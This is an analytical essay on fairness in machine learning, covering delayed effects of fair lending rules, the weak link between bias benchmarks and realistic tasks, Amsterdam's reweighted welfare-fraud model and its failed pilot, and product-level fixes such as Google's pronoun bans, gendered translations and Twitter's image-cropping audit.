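Fairness metrics describe a decision when it is made, but the decision can also have later effects. For example, a borrower who fails to repay a loan ends up with a worse credit record, which the next lender will see.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of this process. A bank sees each applicant's credit score, which indicates the chance *r* that the applicant will repay. The bank earns a profit on each repaid loan and takes a larger loss on each default. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. People who get no loan keep the score they had. The expected change for a borrower is

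75*r* − 150(1 − *r*),

which is positive when *r* is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns it, the bank breaks even only when *r* is 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in borrower's score | Bank's average result (profit on a repaid loan = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 85% | +41.25 | +0.25 |

People with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying a loan would gain from one on average, but a bank that maximises profit turns them down. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend to them helps them, but if it also makes the bank lend to people who are less likely to repay, it lowers the credit scores of people it was meant to help.

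Demographic parity, which here means lending to the same share of each group, could lower the average credit score of a minority group, as an example with invented numbers shows. A bank has 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Without the constraint, it lends to 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority, and all these borrowers have an 85% chance of repaying. The next 40 people in the minority have a 50% chance. To equalise the rates, the bank could cut its lending to the majority to 20%, giving up 360 loans worth 0.25 units of profit each, or 90 units in total. Or it could raise its lending to the minority to 60%, making 40 more loans that lose 1.5 units each, or 60 in total. The second option costs the bank less. If the bank chooses it, the minority's original 20 borrowers gain about 41 points each on average and the 40 new ones lose 37.5, so the average score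 across the whole minority falls by nearly 7 points. Without the constraint, it would have risen by about 8.

If the two groups had been the same size, cutting loans to the majority group would have cost much less. The bank would then have satisfied demographic parity by levelling down, that is, by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

Liu and colleagues give three general conditions for harm. First, an unconstrained bank must be lending to the protected group at a rate low enough to raise the group's average score, as expected when the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to gain from a loan than the borrower does. Second, lending to the protected group at the majority's rate must be enough to lower that average. Third, the protected group must be a small enough share of the population that the bank would rather lend too much to it than give up profitable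 loans to the majority.

Equal opportunity requires a bank to lend to the same share of people who would repay in each group. This constraint can also lead the bank to lend too much. In some populations, it makes the bank lend less to the protected group than it would without the constraint. Liu and colleagues found cases where demographic parity harms a group and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the reverse is true, so neither is always safer.

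They tried the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, treating the population as 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. When it cost ten times the profit, demographic parity did not lower the average, because the bank was so cautious with everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

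The scores were real, but Liu and colleagues chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. The simulation shows that this harm is possible with realistic groups, not that any bank has caused it. An average credit score also leaves out whatever the borrower needed the money for. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends that group too little to begin with, so a fairness constraint has more room to help before it does harm. As in the reweighting experiments by Ionescu and colleagues, the same correction can help or hurt depending on how accurate the records are.

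The lending model covers only one round. Over many rounds, an institution's decisions can shape the data it uses to make later ones, as when police patrol a district more heavily, record more crime there, and use those records to plan the next patrols. A model can also fail before any feedback begins if the people it is used on differ from those in the test, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

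### Tests that don't match the task

A credit model performs one task, but people use language models for thousands, so anyone testing a language model for bias must first choose which tasks to test.

Many bias benchmarks use short puzzles that few real users would pose. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) call these "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models*. One test gives the model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is, then repeats the question with "she". If the model is more confident in its answer for "he", the test counts that as bias. Another gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next.

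Lum and colleagues checked whether such tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They had seven models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short passages for people learning English. Each task covered 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 attempts at each, and the researchers counted the male and female pronouns.

The same three measures apply to the puzzles and the realistic tasks. "Stereotype" is how far the model follows the existing gender majority in each occupation, "neutrality" is how far it strays from an even split within each occupation, and "skew" is how far it leans toward men overall. The choice among them matters a great deal. Women are the majority in 20 of the 40 occupations and men in the other 20, so a model that wrote only about women in the first 20 and only about men in the rest would have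 a perfect skew of zero but the worst possible results for stereotype and neutrality.

Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one looked least biased on all the trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks, each with three measures), while choosing a model at random would get three right on average. The results for Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a team that had tested bedtime stories would have learned little about bias in its language exercises.

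Nine comparisons of three models are too few to show whether a benchmark is useless or only weak. The models are also old, the study covers only gender and occupation, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of sampling what real users type. Counting pronouns in a story is closer to real use than a grammar puzzle, but it still doesn't measure any effect on a child. Even so, a company that cites a benchmark as evidence about its product should show that benchmark scores are related to the product's behavior, and Lum and colleagues found no sign that they are. A product that always picks the top-scoring word can also turn a slight lean into a constant one, which tests based on word probabilities can miss.

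Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that unfairness in generative models, which produce text or images, persists mainly because researchers evaluate it badly, and less because they lack ways to reduce it. To support this, they tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 3,200 generated texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often stereotyped keywords appeared and recorded the rate for the worst-affected group.

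| Task | Worst group's rate of stereotyped keywords |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would pass this model if they tested it on memos but fail it if they tested it on anything else. Even with the same prompts, the rate varied from 9.4% to 12.5% when the random seed changed.

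The instability is real, but it only partly supports the thesis. The four prompts ask for different kinds of writing, so each auditor may be right about the task they tested. If so, a company selling a story-writing product should worry about the 23%, while one selling memo software may not need to. That fits Lum and colleagues' finding that bias depends on the task, and it suggests that there is no single answer to whether the model itself is fair. The stories also exceeded the 5% line for all four groups, so the table shows how much stereotyped language the model produced rather than how differently it treated the groups.

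Vladimirova and colleagues point out that customers use a served system, meaning the model together with safety filters, default instructions and rules about when to refuse. They cite research that found such filters refuse requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality or religion involved. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, so they would not detect that one group is refused more often than others for asking the same question. In the Qwen test itself, refusals were close to zero.

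They propose a "Fairness Card", a standard form on which developers would state the prompts, settings, groups, scoring method and treatment of refusals behind any fairness claim. They acknowledge that companies could choose flattering prompts and still fill in the card, and that the card doesn't directly address allocative harm. They also consider the objection that the main obstacle is data, training and deployment, and reply that without a sound test, nobody can tell whether a change to any of those worked. That is a good reason to improve testing, but it doesn't show that poor testing is the main cause of unfairness, because a team could measure a problem perfectly and still be unable or unwilling to fix it.

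### Could engineers optimise the whole pipeline?

An engineer could accept everything above and conclude that debiasing should cover more than individual models and existing tests. Where separately corrected models combine badly, the engineer would test and correct them together. If a fair loan policy hurts borrowers, the engineer would add the effect on borrowers to the model's objective, and if a benchmark doesn't match the product, they would build one that does.

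The recommender study supports this reply. Adding a fairness penalty to a model is ordinary debiasing, and it worked once engineers had applied it to all three models and checked the final ranking. Liu and colleagues propose a similar approach for lending, choosing the policy that most improves the protected group's average score while limiting the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method for training a classifier to satisfy fairness conditions defined by later outcomes, such as a borrower's finances some time after the decision. If such methods worked everywhere, the practitioners' claim would apply only to debiasing one model at a time.

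However, they need information and access to every part of the system, which teams often lack. One company could adjust all three models in the recommender, but an employer can't retrain a grocery service's bidding model, and a college can't correct admissions at the other colleges its applicants have chosen.

The methods also require data on who belongs to which group. Wang and colleagues preferred a training penalty because it doesn't require a user's group when the product is running. But it still requires group labels in the training data, and most of the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed lacked those labels. Such data may become scarcer in the United States. The government is trying to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data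 collection* (2026). Employers could still keep their own records, but fewer might do so.

Later outcomes are even harder to obtain. The credit data that Liu and colleagues used recorded defaults over the following 18 to 24 months, and a team that updates its model every few weeks can't wait that long. The method in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* learns from the measured effects of past decisions. It assumes that a decision will affect the same kind of person in the same way whichever model makes it. That assumption could fail when a new model changes how many people a service handles. A hospital programme that helped 100 patients a month may help each one less if the model starts sending 300.

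Product teams are better placed than outside researchers to run realistic tests, because a company can study how its own customers use the product. Lum and colleagues had to invent their prompts partly because there is so little public data on real use.

Someone also has to choose the method's goal. For the lending policy that Liu and colleagues propose, someone must set a limit on lost profit, and in the college example, someone must decide which admissions count. More data would inform these choices but not settle them, and the people who make them are usually not on the engineering team. In a pretrial case, the pipeline also includes a judge. An engineer can try to predict how the judge will respond to a risk score, but can't adjust that response the way they would adjust a model.

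## What happened when Amsterdam debiased a welfare-fraud model and put it to use?

Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications and found that it wrongly flagged some groups more than others. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, then tried the corrected model on real applicants. Public bodies rarely let outsiders follow all of those steps. The numbers come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains how the investigative newsroom tested the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, covers the people involved.

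Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier figures, though Lighthouse Reports found that the results were much the same.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

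In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

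Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input contributes to a score. It had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The final version left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

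The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people someone had already decided to investigate. The city had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

### The council of welfare recipients

In the autumn of 2021 the city took its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to a later project page from the City of Amsterdam, the council also thought that treating year of birth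 as a risk factor was discriminatory, and worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

The 3% figure isn't quite the right comparison, because Smart Check looked for all kinds of incorrect applications, including honest mistakes. Still, a welfare recipient could reasonably ask why everyone should go through a risk model to find so little fraud.

The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the project from the start.

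The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now describes the council's contribution as "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. That is a fair description of its advice on the variables, but its main advice was to stop, and the city ran the pilot anyway. Elected city councillors had even less say. They learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to begin the pilot.

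### Four ways to compare the first model's errors

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

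The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city decided to equalise the second measure, which it called the "false positive share". An investigation without due cause harms the person investigated, and officials wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. This fits the method in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), where staff work out whom a model could harm and how before they pick a metric. The handbook also warns that structural bias is a social problem first and a technical one second. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, goes further and says that metrics and technical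 fixes are never enough to prevent discrimination.

The chosen measure was easier to calculate because the city only had to investigate the people the model had flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also have needed to know how many of the people who weren't flagged had sound applications.

But the city's measure can make a gap look smaller than it is for people with sound applications. Dividing the second row of the table by the third gives the share of each group with sound applications, about 40% of the non-Dutch and 53% of the Dutch. On the city's measure, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among people with sound applications, it was 70% more likely to do so. If the city had equalised its measure at 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 35% chance of being wrongly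 flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

This matters less in ordinary use. Those shares imply that about half of the cases were worth investigating, so the cases resembled the training data much more than a normal month's applications. If most applications in both groups are sound, the two measures are nearly equal.

Lighthouse Reports defines the two measures separately but calls the city's measure the "false positive rate" in several places, so a reader who takes the names literally could mistake a 29% gap for a 70% one.

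### Reweighting worked in testing

For a more realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

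The city also ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The data scientists reweighted the training data using Kamiran and Calders's method, correcting only for whether an applicant's nationality was Western. They gave more weight to Western applicants' cases and less to non-Western applicants' cases when the cases were worth investigating, and did the reverse when the cases were sound.

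After debiasing, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each nationality group. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed scrutiny. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

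After reweighting, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. It had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting widened that gap. City staff didn't notice because their bias analysis hadn't covered whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

Lighthouse Reports overstates this last result when it calls it mathematically guaranteed and compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. Chouldechova's theorem rules out equalising every measure when base rates differ, but it doesn't rule out narrowing all the gaps at once. If the first model had correctly flagged six more faulty applications for every 100 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged one fewer for every 100 non-Dutch applicants, all four gaps in the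 table would have narrowed. Reweighting alone couldn't have achieved this, because narrowing them all requires a model that makes better predictions, perhaps from better data. The trade-off in Amsterdam was real, but it came from this particular correction.

### The pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city's project page, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Çapkurt (2025) gives the fullest description of the procedure in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, drawing on the city's final evaluation. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them. Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed a closer look. The application form included a notice about the algorithm and an opt-out, which nobody used.

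Lighthouse Reports found that the biases had mostly reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely as before to find a problem.

The city judged the model's accuracy differently. On its project page, it says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. In a January 2024 letter, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, also wrote that the model had selected applications more effectively than the manual process, but that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty".

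These accounts are hard to reconcile. If a model flags more people and is right about the same share of them, it produces more false positives, not fewer. The city may have counted errors after staff had gone through the checklist, while Lighthouse Reports counted them before, but that is a guess. The comparison with caseworkers is also weak. In the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing from the same months to compare it with.

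In late November 2023 Groot Wassink told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the pilot ended in the fall of 2024, apparently a mistake for 2023. According to the city, the alderman made the decision in November and the council agreed on 17 April, evidently in 2024. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date, probably because the pilot itself had finished by then.

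### What went wrong?

Part of the failure has a fairly simple explanation. The model learned from cases of which more than half were worth investigating, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating, and the scores were accurate for those cases. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the odds behind a score of 0.56 become

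0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096,

which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a real chance of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged rather than the share that deserved it, so this is a rough guide. But it helps explain why the model flagged 26% of applications in the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports agrees that the city could easily have fixed the problem by raising the threshold.

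A higher threshold would have spared many people a pointless investigation, whatever their group, but it might not have changed the ratio between groups. Nobody has established why that ratio reversed.

Overcorrection from the reweighting might explain the result for nationality, but it doesn't easily explain the result for sex. The data scientists hadn't corrected for sex, and after reweighting the model still wrongly flagged men more often in tests. Something else seems to have differed between the tests and the pilot. The applicants may have been different, and the people deciding which flags were wrong may have judged differently, since staff with a checklist did the first check in the pilot and experts had done it in the test. The pilot results resemble the caseworkers' pattern of errors, with women and Dutch nationals worse off, although this could be a coincidence.

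The gap may also be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women had applied. A 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The true numbers may differ, but the pilot was small enough that the city's word "inconclusive" seems defensible, at least for sex. It is harder to defend the alderman's later remark that he could not have justified a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

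### Correct it again, redesign the process, or don't build it

De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining the model, for perhaps another 12 months. They had good reason, since the city could have corrected more than one attribute, used training data with a better mix of cases and set a higher threshold. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, told the reporters that any solution would take trial and error, and asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

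Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more correction would never be enough. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to migrant women, and that fixing this might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. The pilot's numbers support at least part of his argument. Sex, nationality and parenthood together make eight groups, which would average only 51 flagged people each in the pilot. To measure bias in groups that small, the city would have needed a much longer trial, which would have wrongly flagged more people.

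Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies the city consulted, objects to the standard that Groot Wassink applied. Çapkurt points out that nobody can exclude bias with certainty, so the city needed to decide how much was acceptable, which it never did. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, also complained that all the city's protocols had obscured political questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

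Amsterdam did more than reweight Smart Check to reduce bias. The city also chose an explainable model, consulted welfare recipients, offered an opt-out and had a person review each flag before an investigation began. The consulting firm Deloitte, among others, approved the project. Practitioners who favour system-level design could cite Smart Check as a model that passed its fairness test and still gave disputed results in use, but if the pilot failed, these other safeguards failed along with the reweighting.

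The city largely kept the same consequences for being flagged. It could have replaced some investigations with a phone call about a missing document, so that a wrongly flagged applicant would lose only ten minutes. But its freedom to do so was limited because, a spokesperson said, the national welfare system obliges municipalities to punish. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it. A mistake by that model would usually mean an unnecessary letter. Both ideas are plausible, but the pilot provides no evidence for either.

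The Participation Council had opposed using any model, and van der Vliet felt that the result confirmed its fears. In early November 2023 de Zwart also advised the city to stop, arguing that it had not shown that it needed the algorithm enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Bodaar, who had worked on the project, came to agree that the city should not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that it could have hired people to contact residents in person instead.

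Stopping did not make the process fair, because applications went back to the caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision", since the old process is biased too. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminates and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

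## What design changes do teams make instead, and what do they cost?

Amsterdam corrected its model but mostly did not change how it treated the people the model flagged. Teams that build consumer software often leave the model alone and change the product around it instead. They can ban certain outputs, change the rule that turns scores into an output, redesign the screen, or let users decide. With image generators, they can also rewrite a request before the model receives it.

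Many of these are fail-soft changes, and some simple arithmetic shows when a team would want one. Suppose a correct output does an amount of good *B*, a wrong one does an amount of harm *H*, and the product is wrong with probability *p*. Showing the output does more good than harm on average only if (1 − *p*)*B* is larger than *pH*, which is the same as

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a mistake does 999 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the product has to be right more than 99.9% of the time to do more good than harm. Debiasing tries to lower the error rate, *p*, for the group that suffers most of the errors. A fail-soft change lowers the harm from each error, *H*, or gives up the benefit of a correct answer, *B*, by withholding the output. Nobody has good figures for *B* and *H*, and they usually fall on different people, so the formula can't settle disagreements, but it helps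 clarify what they are about.

### Banning an output

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. The block was still there eight years later, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Reporters loaded 44 images into the app and searched them. It found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had the same gap, and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

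Two former Google employees blamed the original mistake on training data with too few photos of Black people, so the obvious debiasing fix was to add more. Google says it has diversified its image data, but it kept its block on ape labels because it decided that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while". Mitchell argued that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that with billions of users, someone will notice even a one-in-a-billion mistake.

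Blocking the labels for apes and monkeys makes it harder for people to find their pictures of these animals, which is a small loss for most people and a larger one for a zookeeper. The block is certain to work, but only in the narrow sense that it stops the app from displaying those words.

But it hides the model's correct labels as well as its wrong ones, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the model still makes the mistake. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell primates from people, but that the companies feared for their reputations if it got one wrong. Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo, did not name a gorilla but found other pictures of gorillas that matched the photo, which fits his guess.

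The block also didn't prevent similar mistakes in other products. Years after the Photos mistake, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked there at the time. Google fixed the fault before releasing the feature to users. Photos has since gained a search tool based on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google promised users an easier way to switch back to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The 2023 test therefore can't show what users of either tool would find now.

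Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, has a similar ban with a better justification. When a Google researcher testing it typed "I am meeting an investor next week", it suggested asking whether the recipient wanted to meet "him". It suggested "her" for a nurse, according to *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), the developers' paper. The team removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun.

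Google blocks Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns, so users have to type "him" or "her" themselves. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him' from its new AI*, a Reuters story published by Global News, reports that about 15 engineers and designers first tried several other remedies and found none that was free of bias or worth the trouble. The ban affected fewer than 1% of the suggestions the software would otherwise have made. Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist* cites Google as saying that the ban was in place when the feature launched in 2018, so users didn't lose suggestions they were used to.

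A good enough model can tell a person from a gorilla because the photograph contains the information it needs, but the sentence about the investor doesn't indicate the investor's sex. If three in ten of the investors people write about were women, a model that always suggested "him" would be wrong 30% of the time, and more training on such sentences couldn't lower that rate. A model adjusted to suggest each pronoun equally often would treat the sexes evenly but be wrong half the time. Leaving the pronoun out is better than either option.

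A ban covers only the words its designers thought to list. Reuters found that phone keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman". Some bans also remove information beyond a pronoun, as the captioner's switch to "healthcare professional" did.

### Showing both answers

Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English often has to choose a gender the original doesn't give. Google Translate used to turn the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor", and for a nurse it chose "she". In December 2018 it began to show both forms, as Kuczmarski announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (2018).

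Most of the work needed to show users both a masculine and a feminine translation was in the models rather than the interface. Johnson (2018) explains in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that one model judged whether a Turkish sentence left the gender open. Google also retrained the translation model to accept a marker specifying a masculine or a feminine version. Software then compared the two translations and displayed them only if they were identical apart from gender. If one used "really" and the other "actually", users got the single default translation.

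That last check was meant to protect quality, but it made the system fall back on the translation that had caused the complaints whenever it was unsure. About 10% of Turkish queries left the gender open and should have had two translations. The system showed both forms for about 60% of those, so about 40 in every 1,000 Turkish queries still got only one.

*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes Google's second method, which starts with the ordinary translation. If that translation contains a gender that the original lacks, another model rewrites only the gendered words to produce the alternative. Google measured how often each system chose a gender that the original had left open. Compared with the old single translations, the first method had cut such choices by 60% in translations from Turkish. The rewriting method cut them by 95% for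 Turkish and by at least 90% for Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

This is the clearest measured gain from any of the product design changes here, and it depended on a measure that doesn't compare groups, as fairness metrics usually do. A translator that tossed a coin between "he" and "she" would satisfy demographic parity, but it would show no improvement on Google's measure because it would still choose a gender every time.

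Google reported these figures, which describe what appeared on the screen rather than any effect on readers. Readers have to choose between two translations, and software that passes a translation straight to another program may have room for only one. Neither version included non-binary people, though Google said it planned to address non-binary gender later.

### How Twitter's crop chose between faces

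Twitter started cropping photos with a machine learning model in 2018, so that pictures would be a consistent size and people could see more posts at a glance. The company had trained the model on records of where people look in a picture. The model gave each point in a photo a saliency score, an estimate of how strongly it would draw the eye, and the software placed the crop around the point with the highest score.

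In September 2020 Twitter users posted examples in which the crop kept a light-skinned face and cut out a dark-skinned one. Others had complained of crops that centred on women's bodies. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its own tests hadn't shown racial or gender bias. Those tests used 200 trials for each pair of groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction, so they could easily have missed a moderate preference.

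Three Twitter employees then ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) sorted celebrity photos from Wikidata, a public database, into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they joined a random photo from each group side by side and recorded which one contained the model's top-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. If the model were unbiased, the point would be in each group's photo half the time, but when white women were paired with Black men, it was in the woman's photo 63.5% of the time.

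The figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) imply that the cropping model chose women over men about 58% of the time and white people over Black people about 54% of the time. The racial gap was larger among women, where the model chose the white person 57% of the time, than among men, where it did so 52% of the time.

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, which accounts only for chance in which photos were drawn. They had 213 photos of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in a comparison of 10,000 pairs. The test measures precisely how the model treats these celebrities, but it is weaker evidence of how the model treats people in ordinary users' photos.

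The preference by race also depended on how the researchers set up the comparison. When they scored each photo on its own and compared the top scores, the model still favoured women, but among men it now favoured Black men. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to contrast, since most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. They call this explanation speculative and say it wouldn't excuse the result. They didn't check whether the eye-tracking records contributed to it. It isn't clear what those records were, since *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a separate audit, points out that Twitter's research paper listed three public data sets while its blog also mentioned other third-party data.

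To check the complaint about women's bodies, the researchers tested 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all tall pictures with more than one eye-catching region. At most 3 in each 100 were cropped away from the head, and those crops centred on things like the number on a sports jersey. This is decent evidence that the model had no strong tendency to pick out women's bodies. But a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of several percent, which would affect a lot of photos on a platform as large as Twitter.

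The rule for using the scores made things worse, because always taking the top score turns a tiny difference into a constant preference. Suppose a photo shows two people whose faces score 0.51 and 0.49. The crop goes to the first person every time anyone posts the picture. If the software instead chose between them in proportion to their scores, the second person would appear in about 49 posts out of 100. Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. Because users share a few pictures very often, a small difference in scores can decide which person millions of people associate with an event.

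The effect is less extreme across different photos because scores vary from picture to picture. This is why white women were chosen over Black men in 63.5% of pairs rather than all of them. Yee and colleagues illustrate argmax bias with a photo of several AI researchers, where using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moves the crop from the bottom half of the picture to the top. They left measuring the overall size of argmax bias to later work.

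### Why Twitter stopped cropping

Yee and colleagues set out several alternatives, each with its own drawbacks:

| Alternative | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a point at random, in proportion to its score | People with similar scores appear about equally often | The same photo can get different crops, some of them showing nothing interesting |
| Average the highest-scoring points | One slightly higher score no longer decides everything | With one person on each side, the crop may show the gap between them |
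| Offer the user several points to choose from | The user can avoid a bad crop | More work for the user, and none of the points may suit |
| Let the user choose any point | The user has full control | Tedious for people who don't care how their photos look |
| Show the whole photo | Nobody gets cut out | Very long or wide photos become tiny, and some need padding |

Choosing at random or averaging would have kept the model and reduced argmax bias without requiring any extra work from users. But Yee and colleagues advised Twitter to stop using the model for cropping where it could, because they thought equal rates across groups would leave the main problem in place. Cutting one person out of a photo of two can mean something different when the post is about software engineers than when it is about criminals, and the model doesn't take the post's subject into account. A viewer who sees a crop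 of a woman's torso can't tell that the model chose it because of a jersey number. More basically, automatic cropping assumes that every photo has a best crop that eye movements can predict, when the person posting it may want people to look at something else.

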